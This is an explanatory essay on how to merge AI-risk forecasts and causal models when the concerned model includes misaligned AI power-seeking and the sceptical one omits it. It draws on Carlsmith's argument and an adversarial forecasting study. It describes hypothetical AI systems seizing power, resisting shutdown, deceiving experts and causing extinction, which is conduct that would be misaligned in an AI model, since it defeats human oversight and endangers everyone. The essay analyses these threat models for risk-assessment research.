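# Merging AI Risk Models When One Contains a Variable the Other Lacks

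## Two models of AI catastrophe and a variable only one contains

Researchers and forecasters disagree widely about how likely artificial intelligence is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another event that destroys most of the potential value of humanity's future. One careful person puts the probability at one in five, while another who knows the same arguments puts it at about one in eight hundred. People who disagree about the probability also tend to disagree about how a catastrophe would happen. Many of those who are worried include an intermediate step in their reasoning, in which AI systems gain power that their makers never meant them to have. Many sceptics don't mention this step when they describe the coming century.

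Someone who has to act on these views, or just report them, may want to merge them into a single probability or, more ambitiously, a single model of what causes what. The intermediate step makes this difficult because only the worried person has given probabilities for it, and it is not obvious what to do about the sceptic's missing ones.

### Causal models, and why anyone would merge them

A causal model lists the factors that matter in some situation and shows which ones influence which. These factors are called variables, or nodes, and each can take different values. Rainfall can be low or normal, for example, and a crop can fail or succeed. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020) gives the example of an aid agency that asks two experts about the causes of famine in a region. Both agree that rainfall affects crop yield, so each expert's model has an arrow from rainfall to crop yield,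 plus arrows for any other influences that expert believes in.

An arrow from variable B to variable C means that changing B can change C. *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2020) defines B as a "parent" of C if there is some way of holding every other variable fixed such that changing B still changes C. Only direct influences count as parents, so if rainfall affects famine only through the harvest, it is a parent of the harvest but not of famine.

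Arrows give direction but not strength. For strength one needs conditional probabilities, written P(A|B) and read as "the probability of A given B". Suppose the rains fail in one year out of five, and that the crop fails in 70% of dry years and 10% of the others. The overall probability of crop failure is then

0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22

with each value of the parent counting in proportion to how probable it is. Friedenberg and Halpern themselves use equations instead of probabilities: in their models the value of each variable follows exactly from the others, apart from a few whose values come from outside. Putting probabilities on those outside factors leads back to a model of the kind used here.

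A causal model also lets its user work out the effects of an intervention. If the agency pays for irrigation that guarantees the crop, the modeller deletes the arrow from rainfall to yield, fixes yield at its new value and recalculates everything downstream. A list of probabilities alone does not allow this, because it does not show whether crop failure causes hunger or merely tends to accompany it.

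In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) give several reasons to combine the opinions of people who disagree: a policymaker may need a summary of what the experts think, an analyst may want to score a group's track record, and a board may have to make a joint decision for which it could later be liable. A single probability can be enough for each of these purposes. It usually isn't enough for someone choosing an action, which is the case Friedenberg and Halpern consider. In their example, a scientist consults two experts about a chemical reaction. One has found that temperature changes how readily the reaction occurs, and the other that it changes how much of one ingredient is produced. To decide whether to cool the laboratory, the scientist needs a model that includes both findings, and neither expert has one.

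Merged causal models would not help with the disagreement over AI risk if it were fundamentally moral. *Why They Disagree* (2025) provides some evidence that it isn't. The paper examines arguments that leading proponents and critics of AI made on the Lex Fridman podcast about existential risk, jobs and human relationships, and tries to identify the question that divided the two sides in each debate. It concludes that they differ mainly in their causal models and forecasts, and in what they take intelligence and control to be. Podcast guests are hardly a representative sample of forecasters, but the paper interprets an earlier project, in which experts with opposing views spent months in structured discussion, as supporting the same conclusion.

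### Misaligned power-seeking

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a detailed account of the worried side's intermediate step. He first released the report in April 2021, while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

Carlsmith reserves the word "misaligned" for unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with an AI system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price has done something its designers did not intend, but its behaviour is not misaligned, because nothing was wrong with its objective. Even misaligned behaviour need not threaten anyone's long-term future. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs the electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of them during certain storms. This could do a lot of harm, but the system does not try to acquire more computing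 power or to stop engineers from taking it off the grid.

The grid system lacks misaligned power-seeking, which is an active effort to gain or keep power in ways the designers did not intend, caused by faulty objectives. Carlsmith thinks this is the most plausible route from unintended AI behaviour to existential catastrophe. A system that does not seek power can only do damage with the power it already has, and it will not resist being switched off, so it is hard to see why people would fail to contain the problem in time.

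Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans, and that model can represent what the system would gain from more power over people and things. Carlsmith argues that more power makes almost any objective easier for such a system to achieve, so a flawed objective will usually give it a reason to seek power. He treats this idea, usually called instrumental convergence, as an empirical claim that could turn out false. Training might, for instance, produce planners that never consider power-grabbing plans. He lists this part of the argument among the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

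Carlsmith's argument has six premises, and he assigns each a probability assuming the earlier ones hold. The right-hand column shows the running product of these probabilities.

| By 2070: | Probability, given the premises above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in misaligned ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway | 40% | 20.8% |
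| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in misaligned ways, with high impact (say, over $1 trillion of damage in all) | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

His estimate was about 5%, to which he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note that it had risen to more than 10%. He considers all these numbers tentative. When he used low-end and high-end guesses for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

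The chain is already a small causal model, and it can be made smaller. Let M stand for large-scale misaligned power-seeking, in which AI systems gain power in ways their makers did not intend. M corresponds roughly to the fourth premise. Multiplying the first four probabilities gives 13.5% for M, and multiplying the last two gives 38% for catastrophe once M has happened. The total is still about 5%, but two numbers have replaced six, and the questions about feasibility, incentives and the difficulty of alignment no longer appear separately from the probability of M. Carlsmith's 5% also includes a 35% chance that nobody can build the systems by 2070. If someone can, his numbers give about 8%.

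### Two small models

From here on, the example uses a simplified version of each side's view. Both models take powerful AI as given, and both contain the outcome D, an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned model reaches D through M, while the sceptical model reaches it through a different variable, W, which stands for people using AI to make or release a lethal technology such as an engineered pathogen.

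| | Concerned model | Sceptical model |
|---|---|---|
| Variable on the way to D | M | W |
| Probability of that variable | P(M) = 0.4 | P(W) = 0.012 |
| Probability of D if it happens | P(D\|M) = 0.5 | P(D\|W) = 0.1 |
| Probability of D if it does not | P(D\|not M) = 0 | P(D\|not W) = 0 |
| Total, P(D) | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% | 0.012 × 0.1 = 0.12% |

The totals match the final median forecasts of the concerned and the sceptical participants in a 2023 study, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises. Taking powerful AI as given is a slight simplification, since the median participant on each side put its arrival by 2100 at about 90%. The numbers inside the models are invented, chosen to multiply to those medians. Many other combinations would give the same totals. For example, a concerned model with P(M) = 0.25 and P(D|M) = 0.8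 also gives 20%, so nobody can infer a person's view of M from their total.

Each model lacks a variable that the other contains: the sceptic's has no M, and the concerned expert's has no W. The second gap is easy to overlook when the conversation is about what the sceptics have left out. Carlsmith's report has a gap of this kind, which he acknowledges in a footnote. His estimate excludes catastrophes that do not centre on misaligned power-seeking, such as those in which AI systems empower human actors in the wrong ways, and W is a case of that. He leaves these out because he was estimating a different risk, and he doesn't claim that they can't happen.

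The concerned model in the table is cruder than Carlsmith's, since it sets P(D|not M) = 0 and so rules out any other route to catastrophe. The sceptical model makes the same assumption about W. These zeros simplify the arithmetic. The table cannot settle whether the sceptic's zero should also count as a verdict on M, a variable the sceptic never mentioned.

### Pooling the totals

Both experts have an opinion about D, so it is the easy place to start. Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one, and two rules for doing this are common.

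Linear pooling takes the weighted arithmetic mean. If the concerned expert's probability for D is p, the sceptic's is q, and the concerned expert gets weight w (some number between 0 and 1), the pooled probability is wp + (1 − w)q. With equal weights,

(0.20 + 0.0012) / 2 = 0.1006

or 10.06%.

Geometric pooling works on every possible state of the world separately. For each state it takes the weighted geometric mean of the experts' probabilities, which for two experts with equal weights is the square root of their product. These means generally add up to less than one, so the last step is to divide each by their sum. Looking at D alone, there are just two states, D happens or it does not:

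D: √(0.20 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0155

not D: √(0.80 × 0.9988) ≈ 0.8939

Pooled P(D): 0.0155 / (0.0155 + 0.8939) ≈ 0.0170

or 1.70%.

The same two opinions, with the same weights, have produced answers that differ by a factor of almost six. The two rules hardly differ on milder disagreements. Elkin and Pettigrew open their book with three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%; linear pooling gives 50% and geometric pooling about 49%. The results diverge when one opinion is close to zero. If the sceptic had said 0.0012% instead of 0.12%, the linear pool would barely move, from 10.06% to 10.00%, while the geometric pool would fall tenfold, from 1.7% to 0.17%. This is because linear pooling depends on the difference between the sceptic's two answers, which is tiny next to 20%, while geometric pooling depends on their ratio, which is large. Elkin and Pettigrew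 hold that no single pooling rule suits every occasion. Anyone who quotes a pooled figure for AI risk has therefore made a substantial choice of rule, even before dealing with a variable that one model lacks.

But neither 10.06% nor 1.70% is much use to someone deciding what to do. Suppose a funder is considering a grant for alignment research, which tries to give AI systems the objectives their makers intend. If the research would halve the probability of M, it would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10% in the concerned model. The sceptical model doesn't contain M, so the research would leave its risk estimate unchanged. A grant for strict controls on laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens would reduce the risk considerably in the sceptical model but not at all in the concerned one. To compare the two grants, the funder needs a merged model that contains both M and W and assigns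 probabilities to each.

Pettigrew (2022) points out in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions* that the usual definitions of linear and geometric pooling assume everyone has assigned probabilities to the same propositions. They leave open what the group's probability should be for a proposition to which some members have assigned none. Pettigrew thinks experts normally assign probabilities to different propositions unless someone has given them all the same questionnaire. For example, one climate scientist might publish a probability that seas will rise by at least 60 centimetres by 2100, while another splits the same possibility into three bands.

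That mismatch is fairly mild, since both scientists are at least describing the height of the sea. Here, one model has a value of 0.4 for M and the other has no entry, even though the person who built the second model thought about AI catastrophe and reached an overall estimate without M. What should the merged model have for M?

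## What the absence of a variable can mean

How the merged model should treat M depends on why the sceptic's model lacks it. There are at least five possible reasons, and a reader can easily mistake any of them for a definite claim, either that M has probability zero or that there is no arrow from M to D, so that catastrophe is as likely without misaligned power-seeking as with it.

Those two claims are independent. Someone might expect AI systems to seize money and computing power on a large scale, perhaps several times this century, and still trust courts, banks and armies to cope. Their P(M) is high, but their model has no arrow from M to D. Someone else might agree with Carlsmith that power-seeking would be disastrous but feel certain that no system will ever do it. Their model includes the arrow and sets P(M) = 0. M adds nothing to the risk of catastrophe in either model, so neither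 person would fund the alignment grant. But a real case of large-scale power-seeking would shock the second person, while it needn't worry the first.

### Five reasons for leaving M out

Suppose the sceptic considered M and judged that it has no effect on D. She might say that AI systems could well seize some power, but that people would take it back, as they have from ambitious companies and generals. Although she never drew M, she is claiming that there is no arrow from M to D, which implies nothing about P(M).

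She may instead never have thought of M. Perhaps she built her model from the history of pandemics and weapons programmes, in which no technology pursued aims of its own. Then she has no probability for M, not even zero, and no view about an arrow. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2013) shows how a person's choices distinguish unawareness of an event from assigning it probability zero. An event is "null" for a person if her choices don't depend on what she would get if it happened. If she is certain that M won't happen, M is null for her but its negation isn't, because she cares what she gets in the case she expects. If she is unaware of M, both are null. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) uses a related principle from Modica and Rustichini, that a person is aware of an event exactly when she is aware of its negation. So a sceptic who writes that AI systems will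 never take power is aware of M, however little she has thought about it.

M may also be hidden inside a broader variable. Suppose the sceptic's variable was "a lethal release involving AI", whoever or whatever decided on it, with the same probability of 0.012 that W had. If she attributes 0.002 of that to AI systems acting against their makers' intentions, power-seeking already contributes 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.02% to her total of 0.12%. She doesn't give M probability zero or deny the arrow, so a modeller who adds M to her model as a new cause will count some of the risk twice. Broad nodes like this are fairly common. Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020), in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, reviewed 234 health-research articles that used causal diagrams. Of the 144 that made a diagram available, 25 (17%) had a "super-node", a single node that contains several variables.

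She may also have left out M because nobody asked her about it. If a funder wanted to know the risk from AI-assisted pathogens, she could answer using W alone. Her 0.12% would then be the risk from that one route and wouldn't reflect any opinion on whether there are others, so it would be a mistake to average it with the concerned expert's 20%. Carlsmith's omission of W is of this kind. Conventions for drawing diagrams can also encourage such omissions. According to the epidemiology primer *Causal inference*, a diagram should ideally show every variable that influences two or more others. In the concerned model M influences only D, so the convention doesn't require including it.

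Finally, she may think M is ill-defined. She might ask how much power counts as "at scale", or whose intentions matter when a system has thousands of developers. She has heard of M, but she would reject both P(M) = 0 and P(M) = 0.4. She also doesn't claim that M has no arrow to D, since an arrow must start from a definite variable.

By convention, omitting an arrow between two variables in a causal diagram is a claim that neither directly affects the other. Someone who extends this convention to variables missing from the diagram will read their absence as a denial, which the sceptic made in only one of these five cases.

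### Focus sets

Friedenberg and Halpern formally distinguish rejecting a variable from never considering it. In their framework, an expert supplies her equations and, for each variable, a focus set of everything she considered as a possible cause, including candidates she rejected. The set must include all the variable's actual causes, since she can't conclude that something is a cause without considering it. In a drawing, an ordinary arrow marks an actual cause, a crossed-out arrow marks a rejected candidate, and the absence of a line means she never considered the connection.

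The focus sets help to decide whose account of a variable the merged model should use. Expert 1's model "can explain" expert 2's with respect to some variable if it meets three conditions:

(a) The variable has the same possible values in both models. If one expert records whether a reaction occurs and the other records its speed, their results are not directly comparable.

(b) Expert 1's focus set for the variable contains everything in expert 2's.

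(c) Whenever all the variables in expert 2's focus set are fixed at the same values in both models, then for each result expert 2's model can give, expert 1's model must give the same result for at least one setting of its outside factors.

Roughly, for expert 1's model to explain expert 2's, expert 1 must have looked at everything expert 2 looked at and be able to account for what she found. Two models are compatible if, for every variable they share, at least one can explain the other. The merged model takes its equation for each shared variable from the model that can explain the other. Friedenberg and Halpern finally check that the merged model can explain both originals, and they treat the pair as incompatible if it can't.

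In the example of the two scientists, a reaction needs two ingredients, A and B. The amount of each depends on an outside supply factor with the value 1, 2 or 3, and the temperature can be freezing, cool or hot. The scientists agree about A but disagree about the rest.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Focus set for the amount of B | Supply of B | Supply of B, temperature |
| Amount of B | Equal to supply | Equal to supply, plus 2 if freezing |
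| Focus set for the reaction | A, B, temperature | A, B |
| The reaction occurs if A + B is at least | 9 if freezing, 5 if cool, 4 if hot | 5 |

Expert 1's model can explain expert 2's with respect to the reaction. Both experts record only whether the reaction occurs, and expert 1 considered temperature as well as A and B. For any amounts of A and B the scientist fixes, expert 2 predicts what expert 1 would predict for a cool laboratory, where the threshold is 5. Perhaps expert 2 did all her experiments in a cool room. Expert 2's model can explain expert 1's with respect to the amount of B, since it gives the same amounts whenever the laboratory isn't freezing. The merged model therefore has expert 1's thresholds and expert 2's equation for B.

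This changes what the scientist should do. In expert 2's model, freezing the mixture is a good way to get a reaction because it increases the amount of B. In the merged model, freezing alone always prevents the reaction, since A + B reaches at most 3 + 5 = 8, below the threshold of 9. But if the scientist also raises A to 5 while the supply of B is at 3, the merged model predicts a reaction (5 + 5 = 10), while expert 1's model predicts none (5 + 3 = 8).

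The method in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* doesn't record what each expert considered. It therefore treats the missing arrow from temperature to the reaction in expert 2's model as a denial that temperature affects the reaction, and classifies the two models as incompatible.

### Applying the rule to power-seeking

A probability such as P(D|M) = 0.5 has to become an outside factor to fit Friedenberg and Halpern's equations. Suppose power-seeking ends in catastrophe exactly when people fail to regain control, and a lethal release ends in catastrophe exactly when people fail to contain it. The concerned expert puts the probability of failing to regain control at 0.5, and the sceptic puts the probability of failing to contain a release at 0.1.

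If the sceptic never considered M, her focus set for D consists of W and containment. By condition (b), the concerned model can explain hers only if the concerned expert considered both. Nothing in the original model suggests that he did. If each expert overlooked the other's route to catastrophe, neither model can explain the other, so the models cannot be merged.

Suppose, then, that the concerned expert did consider W and accepted it as a second route. His enlarged model can reproduce everything in the sceptic's model in the case where M doesn't happen, so it prevails on D. The rule supplies no probabilities. But if the modeller takes the figures for M from the concerned expert and those for W from the sceptic, and treats the two routes as independent, the merged P(D) is

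1 − (0.80 × 0.9988) ≈ 0.201

or 20.1%.

Now suppose the sceptic considered both M and whether people would regain control, and concluded that neither affects D. Take a case in which AI systems gain power, people fail to regain control, and nobody releases a lethal technology. The concerned model predicts a catastrophe and the sceptical model doesn't. Both experts considered every factor in the case, so the difference can't be due to something one of them overlooked. The models are therefore incompatible and can't be merged under this rule. For incompatible models, Friedenberg and Halpern suggest weighting each by the decision-maker's confidence in the expert who proposed it. With equal weights, the overall risk is 10.06%, the same as under the linear pool.

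So the answer changes from about 20% to about 10% depending on whether the sceptic had thought about M, even though her own estimate is 0.12% in both cases. Most surveys would never record whether she had thought about M.

*Implementing Causal Perception* (2026), a paper on algorithmic fairness, argues that competing causal models need not be consolidated before anyone draws conclusions from them. It proposes measuring what is at stake when the models differ. For the alignment grant, this is the difference between a ten-point cut in risk and no cut. The funder can use that difference without merging the models, though it doesn't settle whether to make the grant.

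A sceptic who thinks M would be catastrophic but will never happen doesn't contradict the concerned model in this way. Her account of D includes the arrow from M, so the two structures can merge. The remaining disagreement is about P(M), which focus sets can't resolve.

### Whether a longer list is a better one

An obvious objection to the rule is that an expert can list more variables without knowing more. Condition (b) depends on what each expert considered, not how well she considered it. This is less of a worry in the chemistry example, where considering temperature means varying it and seeing what happens. Expert 2's results are observations, and a better theory should account for them. Friedenberg and Halpern's confidence weights likewise measure the decision-maker's trust that each expert observed what she reported. But nobody has run an experiment on M or W at the relevant scale,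 so both experts are reporting judgements. It is much less clear why reproducing another expert's judgement as a special case should entitle an expert to overrule it.

Condition (c) is also easy to meet. If the sceptic who considered M and rejected it never separately considered whether people would regain control, the concerned expert's focus set is larger than hers. His model reproduces all her results on the assumption that people do regain control, so the contradiction disappears and his model prevails because he considered one more variable. A sceptic can do the same by considering everything in the concerned model, plus monitoring that catches power-seeking early. Her model then reproduces the concerned expert's results as the case in which monitoring fails. The rule has no built-in bias towards alarm, but it favours whichever expert was the last to add a variable.

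Friedenberg and Halpern partly anticipate this with a measure of explanation complexity, which counts how many different settings of its outside factors one model needs to explain the other. In one of their examples, an expert finds that a quantity is the sum of three variables, each between 0 and 10. In a rival's model, some other factor determines the quantity and the three variables have no effect on it. The rival's model can reproduce every result, but only by giving that factor a different value for each total from 0 to 30. A decision-maker could reasonably refuse to merge the models when the explanation needs so many settings, or give the merged model less weight. They add that a decision-maker might also discount an explanation that depends on very unlikely circumstances.

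Neither safeguard helps with the extra item on the concerned expert's list. His explanation needs only the setting in which people regain control, which he considers as likely as not.

Treating an unconsidered variable as a blank can also discard evidence. Friedenberg and Halpern describe an expert who skips a variable as "reasonably sure" that it has no effect, though she could be wrong. If that is why the sceptic skipped M, her omission is weak evidence against it, perhaps stronger if she has a good forecasting record. The rule gives this evidence no weight. That seems right when the other expert has experimental results to set against her hunch, but the concerned expert has none. For AI risk, it seems safer to use focus sets to spot apparent contradictions that are really gaps in attention, without assuming that the longer list of variables should be adopted.

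### Finding out what someone considered

Even this limited use requires knowing the focus sets. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest getting them from the expert or her published experiments, but don't explain how.

Standard ways of questioning experts can erase the distinction between ruling out a link and not having considered it. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to build causal diagrams from many people's partial knowledge. In a hypothetical example, a lung specialist knows a lot about smoking but nothing about the effects of travel, and so leaves the link between a visit to Asia and tuberculosis unspecified. Yet one of the basic schemes the paper describes allows only three answers about a pair of variables: the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or there is no link. The specialist would need a fourth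 option to say that they haven't considered the pair.

Another option is to change how experts build the diagram. Lin and colleagues note that if experts start from a blank page and add arrows, the modeller needs further checks to tell the relations they asserted from the pairs they never examined. If experts start with every possible arrow and delete the wrong ones, each absence is deliberate, but most people find it easier to list the links they know than to rule out the rest. The work also grows quickly with the number of variables. Eight variables make 28 pairs, while a 394-variable network that roughly 100 people helped to build would have more than 77,000. The task is smaller for AI risk because the main question is what each expert considered as a cause of D.

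Asking an expert about M can change what they consider. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) models a buyer who doesn't realise that some suppliers have unusually high costs. When a supplier tells her, she revises the contracts she offers and also draws conclusions from his choice to tell her. A sceptic may react similarly when a worried researcher asks about power-seeking. Her reaction is informative because the question alone might change her estimate of D if she had never thought of M, but should not if she had already given M probability zero. Theories of growing awareness try to describe how estimates change when someone learns of a new possibility.

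An interviewer should therefore ask the sceptic for every cause of catastrophe she has considered, including those she dismissed, before mentioning M. The interviewer can then ask separately about P(M) and P(D|M) to find out whether she doubts that power-seeking will happen or that it would lead to catastrophe. The interviewer should also let her answer that M is part of something already on her list, or that she can't make sense of M.

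This still relies on her memory and her willingness to admit a gap. Something she wrote before anyone asked would be better evidence, but people who publish diagrams rarely explain what they rejected. Only 8 of the 144 diagrams that Tennant and colleagues examined came with a citation for even one arrow. Forecasters' written reasons for their probabilities are more promising, because a sceptic who argues there against an AI takeover has considered one. A forecaster who never mentions a takeover may have overlooked the possibility or thought it too implausible to discuss.

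## What AI risk sceptics say about power-seeking

The study behind the example's two totals shows how some sceptics respond when asked about power-seeking. They first gave a total for D. Over the next two months, they argued with people who took an AI takeover seriously and gave probabilities for several events that resemble M.

### Two months of structured disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the peer-reviewed account, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in the December 2025 issue of *Risk Analysis*. Their longer report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, gives the forecasts question by question.

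Eleven of the participants were sceptics. All had taken part in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, where they put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and gave good reasons. Nine were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions, and two were domain experts. The other eleven participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended or approved them.

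The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic worked on it for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics had a reading list on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. Each had to summarise the other's view, and then they looked together for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates of D.

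The concerned group's median for D fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but the sceptics had little to do with it. Three of the six said they were responding to the attention policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after GPT-4's release. One of these three had started to think about regulation and admitted, "I did not really include this as part of my original model." The concerned group's models therefore lacked variables too, and adding this one lowered that participant's forecast by about three percentage points, from 21% to 18%.

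The results also bear on whether the sceptics had never thought of M. After the 2022 tournament, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many of its forecasters had hardly encountered the arguments for AI risk before. If that explained the low totals, two months spent mostly on those arguments should have raised them, but the sceptics' median rose by only 0.02 percentage points. In a survey at the end, several sceptics also listed instrumental convergence, on which Carlsmith's argument relies, among the other side's best arguments. One of them, identified by the alias Eve, thought it possible and perhaps likely under certain conditions.

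Unawareness therefore can't explain these eleven totals, though it might explain a low number from someone who has never heard such a debate. These sceptics had already argued about AI for months in the tournament before they gave even their starting forecasts.

### Forecasts for events that resemble M

The organisers and participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes. They turned 33 of them into questions meant to take about ten minutes each to forecast, and four into questions meant to take about an hour each. For each question, participants gave the probability of some event, usually by 2030, and the probability of D if the event happened. From these answers, the researchers calculated each person's implied probability of D if the event did not happen.

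Several of the events are close to M, but none is M itself. The table gives group medians, with the concerned group first in each cell.

| Event by 2030 | Probability of the event | P(D) if it happens | P(D) if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that leading AI models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.78% / 0.10% |
| A leading model provides a clear example of power-seeking, by deceiving human experts over a sustained period | 15% / 5% | 18% / 0.22% | 21.33% / 0.10% |
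| Developers try to disable a system that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 0.20% | 17.78% / 0.12% |
| An AI system changes or heavily influences a democratic election, autonomously and on purpose | 2% / 0.3% | 20% / 1% | 20.9% / 0.10% |
| Top superforecasters become over 90% sure that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 25% / 0.75% | 25% / 0.19% |

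The evaluators in the first row were ARC Evals, now called METR, which tests whether leading AI systems could be dangerous. The median sceptic thought the finding in that row very unlikely, but would raise P(D) about tenfold if it occurred. Someone who had considered power-seeking and concluded that it has no bearing on catastrophe would have no reason to raise P(D). The median sceptic looks more like the person who thinks M would be dangerous but doesn't expect it to happen.

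If that is right, Friedenberg and Halpern's rule lets the two structures merge, and only the probabilities remain in dispute.

It would be a mistake to think that the dispute is mostly about the probability of the event, though. Write C for the evaluators' finding. The medians for different questions may come from different people, but they are consistent enough to treat as one person's views:

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.10% ≈ 0.11%

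If this sceptic adopted the concerned group's 25% for C and kept her other numbers, she would get

0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.10% ≈ 0.33%

The same calculation with the concerned group's own medians gives about 23%, some seventy times higher. So most of the disagreement would remain even if the two groups agreed on C. The concerned group's median P(D) hardly depends on C. If evaluators find nothing by 2030, AI systems still have seventy years to develop the same abilities, and P(D) stays at 22.78%. In the concerned model of the running example, by contrast, P(D) without M is zero. C is evidence about M, and rather weak evidence for someone already worried, so a modeller can't simply use the sceptics' 1% as their P(M) in the merged model.

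The concerned participants also disagreed with each other about what C would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous systems were arriving sooner than expected. Others thought it would be good news that the evaluation had worked, or expected governments to react. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would close the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5%, which still made it one of the best cruxes in the study. Most of the expected narrowing comes from concerned participants becoming less worried if the evaluators find nothing.

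The sceptics also differed from one another. Blake gave C a probability of 15%, far above the group's median, but would have raised the probability of catastrophe only from 0.196% to 0.22% if C happened. The arrow from these abilities to catastrophe is very weak in Blake's model. Flint gave C 1% and would have gone from 1.10% to 1.30%, combining a low probability with a weak arrow. Claire began with a total probability of 0.0000001%, and the value assigned to M hardly matters to her model as a whole. A merged model built from the sceptics' medians would represent none of the three very well.

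Rosenberg and colleagues also ranked the questions by how much the typical member of each group could expect the answer to change their forecast of D. The only similarity between the two groups' top fives was that each included a question about whether the group's own kind of expert would change their mind. The concerned group's list was mostly about alignment: whether leading alignment researchers would become less worried, whether the evaluators would reach the finding in the first row (listed twice because the organisers asked about it in two forms), and whether anyone would find a theoretical solution. It also included war between major powers. The sceptics' list included the election and shutdown questions, which are about AI systems acting on their own account, and the question about lethal technology, which is the closest in the study to W. The other two were whether superforecasters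 would become more worried and whether the United States and China would join an international body for AI safety.

So real sceptics were watching for both variables. For the median sceptic, the answer to the question about the evaluators' finding would remove a larger share of uncertainty than the answer about lethal technology. The concerned group's median for D, by contrast, was 25% whether or not superforecasters became sure that a lethal technology was coming. Perhaps they assumed that a sufficiently capable AI system would find some way to kill people.

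One result does suggest a sceptical model without M. If most careful people agreed by 2030 on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, the concerned median would drop to 2%, while the sceptics' median would be 0.10% with or without the solution. Anyone who attributes part of the risk to misaligned systems should lower their forecast at least slightly if there were a solution. But a panel chosen by the concerned team would decide whether the solution counted, and the sceptics had little faith in that side's experts. Sceptics who spent ten minutes on a forecast could also easily ignore a drop from 0.10% to 0.08%.

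### Extinction by misuse and extinction by AI

At one participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked everybody about a range of mutually exclusive long-term outcomes. Three were ways AI might cause human extinction by 2100, and the medians for these come closer to a direct answer about M.

| How extinction happens by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| People intentionally use AI to cause it | 0.5% | 0.03% |
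| An AI system causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| An AI system causes it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |

The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of 600 for an AI system killing everyone on purpose, and by a factor of about 17 for people doing so with AI's help (misuse). The two example models would lead one to expect this pattern. But the sceptics' medians for the two routes that begin with an AI system add up to 0.03%, the same as their median for misuse, so half of their very small estimated risk of extinction comes from the kind of route that the example leaves out of the sceptical model. Likewise, the concerned participants put 0.5% on misuse, which the example leaves out of the concerned model.

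The categories don't match M exactly. A system could cause extinction by accident without seeking power, and D includes permanent collapse as well as extinction. Adding medians is also imprecise. Still, most of the second row and some of the third must involve AI systems gaining power that nobody meant them to have.

These sceptics didn't mention M mainly because the organisers' headline question was about a total, which they could give without listing its parts. When the organisers asked about the parts, the sceptics gave estimates above zero. Other superforecasters have similarly given estimates for Carlsmith's premises, taken one at a time.

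This makes double counting a real danger for anyone who merges the models from published totals alone. The sceptics' 0.12% presumably already includes about 0.02 percentage points for AI systems acting on their own aims. If the modeller adds a route through M with the sceptics' own probability, the error is tiny. The error is more serious if the modeller wrongly assumes the sceptics had expressed no view and uses the concerned group's probability, which is several hundred times higher than theirs.

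### The sceptics' reasons

The participants' written comments help show which part of the chain the sceptics doubted. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. The sceptics' median was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%, so the two groups disagree about what happens afterwards. The median sceptic gave about a 20% chance that people would develop such AI but not deploy it widely, whether because of cost, a collective decision or some other reason. The concerned group's median was 4%. An AI system that isn't widely deployed has fewer chances to seize power, so this lowers the sceptics' probability of M regardless of the system's goals.

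The sceptics mostly argued that hostile goals are possible but that nobody has shown them to be likely. Gus said a sentient AI could be benevolent, indifferent or full of hatred, and put the chance that it would seek human extinction at 15%, adding that a few fellow sceptics would think this high. That is not a small conditional probability for something very like the worried side's variable. Gus's overall forecast was low because Gus thought many other things would also have to go wrong.

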